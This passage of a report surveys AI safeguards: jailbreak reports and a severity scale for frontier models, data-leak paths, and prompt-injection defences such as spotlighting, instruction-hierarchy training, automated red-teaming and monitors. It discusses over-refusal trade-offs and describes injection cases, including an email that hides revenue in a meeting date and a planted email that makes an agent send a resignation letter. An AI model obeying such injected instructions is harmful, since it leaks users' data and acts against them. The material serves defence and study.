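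The margin has changed several times since. A new classifier at the end of June flagged more harmless coding requests. In August, Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company had cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring sensitive fields such as virology. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept a wide margin in cybersecurity but reduced false positives to below their level at Fable 5's launch. The safeguards still triggered more often than those on Claude Opus 5, a less restricted model.

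OpenAI faces the same trade-off. In SecureBio's tests with safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But refusals of harmless biology requests rose from 1% to 4.7%. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm the worst missed request could do. A supplier can reasonably accept many mistaken refusals when the risk is biological weapons, but has less reason to when the possible harm is milder.

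### The claims against Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, after learning of a reported jailbreak, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on June 30.

The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, who prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could produce the same exploit code. It concluded that the technique had reached only into the safety margin. It still trained the new classifier mentioned above, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

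A company judging the severity of its own product's failures has an interest in the answer. This finding is stronger than most, because anyone with access to the other models and the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

A security researcher also publicly claimed to have broken Fable 5's controls soon after launch. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* reports Anthropic's reply that the demonstration hadn't bypassed its safety classifiers. Both sides could be right, since a user may talk a model out of a refusal on a subject that the classifiers don't cover. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to the security firm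 0DIN worked on Fable 5 on its first day. The counts for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were 130 and 91. The shutdown cut 0DIN's testing short, so 11 is a minimum, and the firm has a commercial interest in the subject. The drop is still large, but the counts don't measure how much harm each jailbreak allows.

Anthropic and several partners have drafted a scale to settle such arguments. It scores a cybersecurity jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. The total gives a level from CJS-0 to CJS-4, with each level several times more serious than the last. Reviewers can raise the level but not lower it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores, and the Amazon finding would presumably score at or near that level. The scale excludes tricks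 that reveal a system prompt, since Anthropic publishes its own.

One example in the draft is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Scoring this way makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but it also means a jailbreak's rating can fall just because other companies have released more dangerous models.

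### How long an expert needs

Since testers eventually break most systems, the time they need is often more informative than whether they succeed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared two models released six months apart and found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them for certain kinds of request. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time needed for a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours. The institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

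The improvement is uneven. Davies puts the time needed to jailbreak a model at about five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. Across suppliers, breaking the latest models took from 30 minutes to five hours. Models whose weights anyone can download were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Davies attributes the gains to companies deliberately investing in blocking a subset of misuse requests. This explains why a model can look robust in its system card while people post toxic output from it within hours of its release.

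These figures are a year old, and both attacks and defences have changed since. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours of expert labour are now a less reliable measure of how hard a system is to jailbreak. Red teamers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its launch without finding a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic knew of none by June 30. Anthropic also found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Four private firms attacked GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and OpenAI added fixes for them.

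Neither company expects this to last. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* predicts that someone will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. Once a jailbreak is public, others can use it within minutes, however long it took to find. Suppliers therefore depend heavily on quickly noticing and blocking jailbreaks that work.

### Building on someone else's model

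Most companies that deploy AI products don't train the model, so they get these safeguards without choosing them. For example, a bank's customer chatbot might be required not to give investment advice. The supplier's classifiers detect things like weapons and cyberattacks, but they don't check for investment advice. The bank can prohibit it in the system prompt, but a persistent customer may still get the model to give it.

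A separate check on the chatbot's answers is harder for users to get around by persuasion. The bank could train a small classifier to recognise investment advice, or send customers who ask about investments to a fixed page. It can also restrict the chatbot's information and tools, which limits what an attacker gains from a successful jailbreak. Finally, it can identify its users to the supplier. OpenAI lets companies attach a safety identifier to each end user's traffic, so that OpenAI can act against one abusive user with less risk of disrupting the whole product.

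The bank can't set the supplier's thresholds. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* cites Anthropic's figure that this happened in under 5% of sessions at launch. That average may mean little to a particular business, since a security company could see blocks all day and a furniture shop might never see one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that its monitors may also stop legitimate long-running agent tasks, including some not directly related to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the action and continue, but in the programming interface that most products use, the task ends.

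Safeguards can also impose data-retention terms on customers. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 to investigate jailbreaks, and acknowledges that this is a disadvantage with customers. A company that has promised to delete its clients' data sooner would have to change that promise or use another model.

Suppliers also change models and classifiers while products are running on them. Fable 5's coding safeguards became stricter in June and its biology safeguards looser in August, and GPT-6.2 Astra nearly lost a whole set of refusals. A business can partly protect itself by running a saved set of ordinary requests and known jailbreaks after every change. Such testing doesn't protect against a withdrawal like the one in June, when Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. and had to comply at once. Its other models stayed available, so customers who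 had already tested their products on one of them could switch.

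## How does confidential data leak through AI systems, and which controls stop it?

The classifiers that stop jailbreaks detect dangerous subjects such as weapons. The harm from leaking a customer list or an unannounced price depends instead on who receives it, so companies need other controls for confidential data. The right control depends on how the data gets out.

| Path | What leaks | To whom | Can the company undo it? | Main control |
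|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff paste material into an outside service | Source code, customer records, drafts | The service's operator, possibly its other users | Only if the operator deletes every copy | Approved tools, data loss prevention software |
| Retrieval returns a restricted file | Salaries, plans, other people's email | A colleague, or an outsider who gets the answer | No, though it can correct the access rights | Permission checks before retrieval |
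| A model repeats its training data | Personal details, internal documents | Anyone who can use the model | Rarely without retraining or withdrawing the model | Removing the data before training |
| A model reveals its prompt | Passwords, API keys, operator instructions | A user or an attacker | It can replace a key, but not what a thief took with it | Keeping secrets out of prompts |
| An injection sends data out | Anything the assistant can read | The attacker | No | Limits on outbound traffic |

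One incident can involve two of these paths. In EchoLeak, retrieval brought internal files into Copilot's context, and an image request then sent details from those files to the attacker.

### Staff who paste secrets into outside services

In early 2023, Samsung engineers uploaded internal source code to ChatGPT. According to a company memo reported by The Japan Times (2023), Samsung was concerned that such data was now stored on outside servers, would be hard to retrieve or delete, and might eventually be seen by other users. The last concern had some basis, because OpenAI said at the time that it used customers' prompts to train its models (Fortune, 2023).

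A company can reduce this risk by giving staff an approved tool and negotiating its terms. In *The CISO's new privacy mandate in enterprise AI governance*, Gu suggests asking whether the supplier trains on customer data, how long it keeps prompts and outputs, and whether the customer can set that period. A retention limit shortens the time during which a break-in at the supplier could expose the data. But the contract covers only the company's own accounts, so if an employee pastes the same data into a personal account, the supplier's consumer terms apply.

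### Data loss prevention software

Data loss prevention (DLP) software inspects text leaving a company and can block it or mask the sensitive parts. The simplest kind looks for patterns, such as the sixteen digits of a payment card number. Another kind compares text with the company's own documents. *OneShield* (2025) describes one that looks for verbatim or nearly verbatim reuse.

Both kinds depend on the form of the text, and a language model can easily change the form while keeping the information. The tracker in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which follows text from an agent's sources to its tool calls, shows where the difficulty begins. One of its checks calculates

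σ = |LCS(source, output)| / min(|source|, |output|),

where LCS is the longest sequence that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and the bars stand for length. A password that the model copied in full scores 1. A translated or paraphrased sentence can score low even though it means the same, so the tracker also compares embeddings, which tend to be similar for texts with similar meanings.

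A language model can also check prompts before they reach a coding assistant. Park, Kim and Shim (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, built a filter whose model compares each prompt with a policy that security staff write in ordinary language, then allows it, blocks it or marks it for review. This lets the filter consider context, such as whether a key is real or comes from a manual. In a test on 927 prompts, it caught 96.5% of those it should have caught and wrongly stopped 3.0% of the harmless ones.

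The results depend heavily on the model. With the same policy, Llama 3.1 8B caught only 64.1% and wrongly blocked 14.7%. The researchers also constructed the prompts themselves, and real staff may reveal secrets in less predictable ways. If the checking model does not respond in time, the filter blocks the prompt, because Park and colleagues consider a leak irreversible and a false alarm only an inconvenience.

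With labels, a DLP rule doesn't need to recognise confidential content. Staff or software mark a file or email as confidential, and the rule bars the assistant from using anything with that mark. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) tested such a rule with an email about an invented project. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but couldn't disclose the contents, so even a working rule can reveal that a matching email exists.

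In January 2026 Microsoft found that Copilot Chat was summarising confidential emails from users' Sent and Drafts folders despite labels and DLP policies, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026). Microsoft has deployed a fix. Labels can also have gaps by design. According to Microsoft documentation quoted in CX Today's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security*, a label can exclude a document from Copilot in certain Office apps but leave it available in Teams and Copilot Chat. A successful test in Word therefore doesn't show that the label works in Teams.

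### Retrieval that respects permissions

None of these filters reliably catches data sent in a prearranged code. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) describes an outsider who sends an email with hidden instructions for an assistant to look up a project's revenue and propose a meeting on the matching date. The employee asks for a draft reply, sees a friendly suggestion to meet on May 7, and sends it. The outsider then knows the revenue is $7 million. Neither pattern matching nor a comparison of meaning would connect the date to the revenue, and the employee's review didn't catch the leak either.

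Bhatt and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, argue that DLP lacks the most important information, which is whether the recipient has a right to the data. They would check permissions before any document enters the model's context. Most companies already keep an access list for each file, so when a worker asks a question, the software can limit its search to files whose lists include that worker. The model then can't reveal a restricted file, however someone words the request, because it never received the file.

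It matters that ordinary software does this check, because a language model can get it wrong. *ARBITER* (2025) used a language model to help judge which roles could see which documents, and it reached 85% accuracy on a test set. Looking up a name in an access list always gives the right answer if the list is correct. The list is often wrong because somebody shared a folder too widely and nobody noticed. An assistant makes such mistakes more serious by finding files that an employee would never have come across. Bhatt and colleagues cite a 2024 report that Copilot customers had found the assistant could let staff read HR documents and the chief executive's email.

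Checking only the asker's permissions would not have stopped the May 7 leak, since the employee was entitled to see the revenue. Bhatt and colleagues therefore extend the rule to everyone who will receive the output. If A(d) is the set of people allowed to read document d, and P is the set of people in the exchange, the assistant may use d only when

P ⊆ A(d),

meaning that everyone in P is also in A(d). For a reply to an outside supplier, this excludes nearly every internal file. The assistant then has to ask the employee for consent, or, if it sends email without review, leave the file out. This is a substantial loss of usefulness, and frequent requests for consent may lead staff to approve them without reading. But a company that checks only the asker's permissions is trusting the model to keep secrets from everybody else in the conversation.

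### What a model remembers from training

A model can reproduce parts of its training text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 by giving them the opening of a book and asking them to continue. A jailbroken Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% without a jailbreak, while GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter. Most of the experiments, which covered eleven books still in copyright, recovered 10% or less.

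Models have also leaked personal data memorised from their training data, though a customer record that appears there once is harder to memorise than a famous novel, which probably appears many times. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) recounts that researchers extracted names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The paper also describes a later test of a filter that blocked every exact repetition of training text. Slightly altered prompts still got the model to give the information in a different style.

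Removing personal data before training is a more reliable control, but developers have largely neglected it, according to *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026). Those who do it mostly use pattern matching, because running a language model over trillions of tokens would take too much computation. Pre-training filters therefore tend to miss the same kinds of data as simple DLP.

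A company that buys access to a model can't control its original training, but it can control fine-tuning, which is further training on the company's own files. Bhatt and colleagues propose letting a person use a fine-tuned model only if they are allowed to read every document it was trained on. A model for the whole company can therefore be trained only on files that everyone can open, and a model trained on the finance department's files can serve only people with access to all of them. Microsoft uses a version of this method in Copilot Tuning, which looks for large groups of people and documents in which every person is allowed to read every document.

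Differential privacy, which adds noise during training, is an alternative. In its simplest form, it guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy. But a business secret may appear in many related documents, and for k documents the factor grows to e^(kε). With ε = 1, it is about 2.7 for one document and about 22,000 for ten. Restoring the protection takes so much noise that, in Bhatt and colleagues' view, the model is no longer useful.

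### Secrets in the prompt

Developers sometimes put an API key or password in the system prompt so that the model can use it, and instruct the model to keep it secret. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested such instructions against injected requests for the secret. A rule against revealing it "in any form" cut the leak rate from 31.9% to zero, but the rate rose to 48.8% under a rule that listed only specific forbidden behaviours. A developer can't be sure that wording that works now will also stop future requests.

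The researchers also found no leaks in 48 valid trials of ChatGPT, although the underlying model leaked in up to 100% of trials when they accessed it through the API. They couldn't tell which of ChatGPT's protections prevented the leaks. Companies that build on the API shouldn't assume they get the same protections.

Developers can prevent the model from leaking a key by keeping the key in the software around the model. The model writes a request to send a message, and the software adds the key when it contacts the mail service. An attacker might still trick the model into misusing the tool, but can't extract the key and use it elsewhere. If a key has been in a prompt, the operator should treat it as exposed and replace it. Operators can't replace their instructions in the same way, so it's safest to write a system prompt assuming that customers will read it.

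### Limits on outbound traffic

Once an injection succeeds, the last chance to prevent theft is to block the data as it leaves. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that automatically previewed web pages. Instructions in a page's title or description made the agent send private data to an outside server in about 89% of 480 runs. Its summary to the user often looked normal, and checks on the agent's final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks.

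The 89% came from a small open model with the secret placed directly in its context, so it is weak evidence about current commercial products. The study's comparison of defences is more useful. Changing the prompt helped only a little, while restricting which domains the agent could contact and checking where links redirected worked much better. Simple DLP again did poorly, because an attacker could split the data between several requests that each looked harmless.

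A list of approved domains also has weaknesses. EchoLeak used an approved Microsoft service, and ForcedLeak used an approved domain whose registration had expired. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) adds that many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, and that a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

### Safe Url

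OpenAI's alternative, Safe Url, checks the exact address, because an address can carry stolen data, as it did in EchoLeak. OpenAI runs a crawler that records public web addresses and has no access to users' conversations. If the crawler has already recorded an address, it is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets, so ChatGPT can load it automatically. Otherwise, ChatGPT either looks for another source or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

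Users lose little in most cases, although a legitimate page that the crawler hasn't seen will also trigger a warning. OpenAI applies the same mechanism to page visits and bookmarks in its Atlas browser, and to searches and page visits in its deep research feature. OpenAI promises only that the mechanism will prevent an agent from quietly leaking user data through the address itself. A page that passes the check may still contain false information or injected instructions.

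The security blog Embrace The Red, whose author reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in 2023, considers Safe Url a significant improvement. But its post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* notes that small leaks are still possible, because an agent's choice of which public page to visit can convey information. A choice between two equally likely pages conveys one bit, and a choice among n conveys log₂ n bits. This is a slow way to steal a document but could be enough for a short code or the answer to a yes-or-no question. The post suggests preventing an agent from visiting the same address repeatedly. It also warns that a protection helps only where developers apply it, as an earlier version was missing from ChatGPT's Mac and iPhone apps.

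### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode goes further by switching off many of ChatGPT's external connections. OpenAI announced it on February 13, 2026, for organisations on its enterprise, education and healthcare plans, and began extending it to personal and small-business accounts on June 4. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as a setting for a small number of people at high risk, such as executives, and says most users don't need it.

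With the setting on, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request beyond OpenAI's network. Search results may be out of date or missing. Deep research and agent mode stop working, ChatGPT can't download files for analysis, and it may not show images in ordinary answers. Users can't give network access to code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace. They can still upload files and generate images.

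OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists the risks that remain when the setting is on. An injection in a stored web page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. Data may still escape through connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features or newly discovered techniques. The setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It also doesn't change memory, conversation sharing or whether OpenAI may train on a user's conversations, so it offers no protection when an employee uploads a file that should have stayed inside the company.

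Connected apps are probably the largest gap in Lockdown Mode for businesses. In centrally managed workspaces, it doesn't automatically disable every app, so administrators have to choose which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises against allowing any untrusted app, and against letting even a trusted app write where an outsider might see the result. For example, a comment on a shared document could expose data to anyone who can open the document. Read access to a trusted app is less likely to leak data directly, but it can supply the data that an attacker wants.

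Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, approves of Lockdown Mode's design because it enforces limits with fixed rules instead of relying on an AI system to judge whether a request is safe. He also infers from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default configuration doesn't robustly protect against a determined data thief. OpenAI's description supports this inference, since it presents the mode as stricter protection in exchange for lost features. A company could reasonably turn the mode on for its legal team and leave it off for staff who mainly research public information.

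### Shadow AI and the cost of breaches

Shadow AI means AI tools that staff use for work without their organisation's approval. The most detailed recent figures come from the Cost of a Data Breach report that IBM (2026) published on July 29. For the report, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) reports that the researchers conducted 3,558 interviews in 16 countries and regions.

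The rate of shadow AI incidents rose from 20% to 43% in a year, and 49% of those incidents caused data loss or compromise. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) describes the 43% as a share of security incidents, while ComplexDiscovery treats it as a share of the sample. The second reading seems more likely, because ITPro's *AI breaches aren’t just a scare story any more* gave the previous year's 20% as a share of the organisations surveyed. Either way, the figure covers only organisations that had a breach, so it doesn't show how common shadow AI leaks are among companies in general.

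Breaches involving shadow AI cost $5.39 million on average, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. In the previous year the averages were $4.63 million and $4.44 million, so the difference roughly doubled, from $190,000 to $400,000. These figures don't show that shadow AI caused the extra cost, because companies that fail to control AI tools may also have weak security in other ways.

The share of organisations reporting a security incident involving their own AI models or applications rose from 13% to 21%. Of the organisations with an AI-related breach, 92% lacked proper access controls on their AI systems. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) puts the average loss from prompt injection at $5.89 million. Published incident reports seldom provide evidence of real damage from injections. This figure provides some, but IBM names no victims. Only about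 126 of the 602 organisations (21%) reported incidents, and these fell into several categories, so the prompt injection average may rest on few cases.

IBM paid for and analysed the research, and it sells the kinds of security products that the findings support. ComplexDiscovery also notes that Ponemon didn't draw a statistical sample, estimated costs indirectly instead of using financial records, and probably over-represented organisations with more mature security. The sample also changes each year. A rise from 20% to 43% is probably real, but small differences in these figures mean little.

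### Do bans reduce leakage?

After the 2023 leak, Samsung barred staff in one of its largest divisions from using ChatGPT and similar tools on work computers, tablets and phones. Samsung said the restriction was temporary, until it could provide a secure way to use such tools (KED Global, *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools*). Amazon warned its employees against uploading confidential information, and JPMorgan and Bank of America reportedly banned ChatGPT. The reports on these bans don't compare the number of leaks before and after, so they don't show whether the bans worked.

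IBM's figures don't show whether banning AI tools works either, because the published results don't compare organisations that banned them with those that allowed them. Shadow AI incidents doubled, which may mean that bans fail, but looser control could also explain part of the increase, since the share of organisations with strict approval processes for AI fell from 45% to 38%.

Blocking AI sites on company devices should stop some leaks, particularly careless ones, but it is unproven that such bans reduce leakage overall. Employees can still photograph a screen or retype a paragraph on a personal phone. Leakage should fall if most staff stop using AI for work, but it could rise if they continue on personal accounts, where the company lacks the contract terms and records that an approved tool would provide. The outcome probably depends on how useful staff find the tools and whether they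 have an approved alternative.

A written ban without enforcement is weaker still. Gu calls a written policy necessary but insufficient, because the company also needs to detect risky use. ComplexDiscovery suggests looking for unapproved tools in network traffic, login records and expense claims. Only 29% of the organisations in IBM's study regularly audited for unapproved AI, so many of the others would have had trouble telling whether a ban was working.

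## Can a model be trained, or a filter built, to ignore injected instructions?

Permission checks and limits on outbound traffic protect data even when an assistant obeys an attacker. Developers also want the assistant to ignore the attacker's instructions. In one respect this is harder than stopping a jailbreak. A model can refuse a harmful user request, but an assistant that finds a planted instruction in a supplier's email has to ignore the instruction and still use the rest of the email to answer a worker's question.

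### Marking untrusted content

Spotlighting changes the appearance of untrusted text so that a model can distinguish it from instructions. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft tested three versions in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the text. Datamarking puts a symbol between the words, so "please see the invoice" becomes "please^see^the^invoice". Encoding converts the text to a code such as base64, which a capable model can read directly. In each version, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to follow any instructions in the marked text.

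The researchers generated 1,000 documents containing an instruction to forget the task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, roughly 50% to 60% of the attacks worked, and a plain warning in the system prompt hardly helped. Delimiting cut the success rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo worse at ordinary tasks, though GPT-4 handled it well.

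These were simple attacks on models that are now old, and nobody adapted them to the defence. Hines and colleagues warn that an attacker who learns the system prompt could insert matching delimiters. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reports that a version that inserted a mark every eight characters in an email worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger the model. If so, the marks may work more by garbling familiar attacks than by identifying where text came from. This would fit Ye and colleagues' finding that role tags have surprisingly little effect on how a model interprets text.

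### Training an instruction hierarchy

Spotlighting leaves the model unchanged. OpenAI has instead trained models to prioritize instructions in the system prompt over those from the user, and the user's over any in web pages or other tool results. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., 2024) compared existing models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges.

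"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes training a model to answer as if it had never seen a lower-ranked instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranked one. If a user asks whether the Philadelphia 76ers won last night, and a search result tells the model to email the conversation to a stranger, the model should only answer the question about the game. The training also taught the model to follow both instructions when they were compatible, such as a system prompt for a car sales bot and a user's request to speak Spanish.

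With GPT-3.5 Turbo, this training improved resistance by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack that the researchers had left out of training. The model also refused some harmless requests that looked like attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to keep working. Their version treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as illegitimate, which is simple but would also stop an assistant from following an installation guide when its user asked it to.

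OpenAI now places the developer, the company that builds a product on the model, between the system level and the user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the hierarchy as a procedure that starts with all possible responses and works down the ranks. If B is the set of responses still allowed and C is the set that satisfies the next instruction, the new allowed set is

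B ∩ C if any response satisfies both, and B otherwise.

The model should therefore follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it can do so without breaking a higher-ranked one. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a maths tutor whose developer forbids giving away answers. When a student asks for just the answer, the trained model offers a first step instead.

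Each training task in IH-Challenge pairs a high-ranked instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN, with a short program that checks whether a response obeys it. An attacking model writes a lower-ranked message, tries it on the model being trained, and revises it several times. The model being trained then answers the final message and earns a reward only if the program finds that it obeyed the high-ranked instruction. Using a program avoids the mistakes an AI judge might make.

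A model could also earn rewards by refusing every request that mentions a password. Some tasks therefore state that the password isn't confidential and count a refusal as a failure. Without these tasks, the average score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

The training raised GPT-5 Mini's average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. On OpenAI's own fixed set of injections, the score rose from 44% to 100%. But people who were offered a cash bounty and could keep revising their attacks broke the trained model in 11.7% of their assignments, down from 36.2%. They were attacking different tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a perfect score on a fixed set of attacks doesn't rule out success by a persistent attacker.

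A hierarchy also depends on the software labelling each piece of text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained this way gives more influence to any text with a privileged label, so a mislabelled web page could be more dangerous than it was before the training. According to *AutoPI* (2026), Anthropic also found that training a model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes into the chat, as many people do when they want to know what an email means.

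Operators who can't train a model can describe the hierarchy in the system prompt, but this helps little when instructions conflict, according to earlier studies reviewed in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026). Those studies also found that models respond more to claims of social authority than to the intended ranking.

### Training against automated attackers

Training of any kind works best against attacks that the developer has already found, so developers now use models to find more of them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this approach for a browser agent that clicks and types on the user's behalf. OpenAI trains the attacking model by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many attacks and adjusts towards those that work. In one demonstration, a planted email made the agent send a resignation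 letter to the user's chief executive instead of drafting an out-of-office reply, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*. ITPro reports that OpenAI then trains the agent against its best automated attacker, giving priority to attacks that the agent currently fails to resist.

The agent can learn from a reward such as

U × (1 − A),

where U is 1 if the agent finishes the user's task and A is 1 if it carries out the attacker's. An agent that obeys the attacker gets nothing, and neither does one that stops work as soon as an email looks suspicious.

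In November 2026, *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues) tested whether collecting more successful attacks makes this training better. It used two published attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each generator attacked two small open models on 560 practice tasks, and the researchers kept every injection that worked. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith produced 7,132 successful injections covering 68.75% of the tasks, and RL-Hammer produced 4,282 covering 33.39%.

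The researchers then retrained each model on each collection in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by having it imitate correct actions. They tested the retrained models on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, with three attacks not used in training. The hijack rates below are for whichever of the three attacks worked best.

| Model and training method | Hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | Hijacked after training on PISmith's attacks | Ordinary tasks completed (before training; after RL-Hammer; after PISmith) |
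|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 61.9%; 54.6%; 60.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 61.9%; 49.5%; 53.6% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 40.2%; 29.9%; 25.8% |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 40.2%; 15.5%; 16.5% |

The agent trained on PISmith's larger collection was easier to hijack in three of the four comparisons. But only one of those differences is large, at 19 tasks against 11, and the other two are one task and two tasks. All the agents compared had also received some training. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, notes that the team chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. Training on either collection was therefore better than none for that model.

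He et al. think that many of the attacks were nearly identical. Once a generator finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can earn more rewards by repeating the trick on other tasks. Both generators have measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

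To test this explanation, the researchers used a language model to describe how each successful attack worked, then reduced the descriptions to a small "dictionary" of strategies. They scored how well the dictionary explained attacks from another source, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving after the early rounds even though the number of successful attacks it had found kept growing.

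This explains why thousands of extra attacks might add nothing, but less clearly why they would do harm. Perhaps the repeated tricks crowd out rarer ones in training. In a separate experiment that *AutoPI* cites, adding generated attacks that clustered around two templates raised the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%.

PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, gives the attacker an extra reward of 1 minus the dictionary score whenever an attack succeeds, so a new strategy earns a higher reward than a reworded old one. After the agents were trained on the resulting attacks, ready-made injections almost never worked on them. Attackers who could revise their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks. The retrained Qwen3-4B completed 65.0% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the original. By contrast, Llama-8B's low hijack rates after imitation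 training may be partly due to the agent completing few tasks of any kind.

Automated attackers also need a target they can sometimes beat. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) found that an attacker trained on an easy model still failed against a leading one, so it got no rewards to learn from. The paper's solution is to train the attacker against gradually harder targets. Buyers can learn little from the number of attacks in a supplier's training set unless they also know how many techniques those attacks cover and whether the supplier tested the agent on techniques kept out of training.

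### Separate detectors

An operator can add a detector without retraining the assistant. As with jailbreak classifiers, input detectors such as Meta's Prompt Guard score incoming emails and web pages, and the software blocks anything above a threshold. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested two versions of Prompt Guard on 8,400 business emails, in pairs that differed by one clause. One email in each pair claimed the assistant already had permission to act, and the other said, for example, that an automated reply would be fine. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59.

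The test was deliberately hard. The emails contained none of the crude override phrases that such detectors learn to find, and the detectors had no information about what the user had authorised. The detectors may still be useful against the cruder injections that surveys have repeatedly found on the open web, but the result supports OpenAI's view that input filters usually miss well-developed attacks.

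A detector can instead look at what the assistant is about to do. If the worker asked for a summary and the assistant proposes to forward contracts, the mismatch is visible however the attacker worded the email. Guo and colleagues tested a monitor in which a second copy of the model read the conversation and rated from 1 to 5 how well the assistant's response followed the hierarchy. The monitor cut the human attackers' success rate from 11.7% to 7.1% and slowed an automated attacker that was learning by trial and error.

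The monitor helped less against fixed attacks, because GPT-5 Mini already resisted most of them after hierarchy training. The extra safeguards that the researchers tried made the model slightly more robust but reduced its capability by more. A monitor that reads the whole conversation also reads the attacker's text, so an attacker can try to manipulate both models at once.

### Claims that an assistant can't check

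Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that separating instructions from data doesn't solve the harder cases. For example, an email might ask for a travel refund and say that the department head has approved it. An assistant that handles refunds should act on that statement only if it is true, but the wording is the same whether it is true or false.

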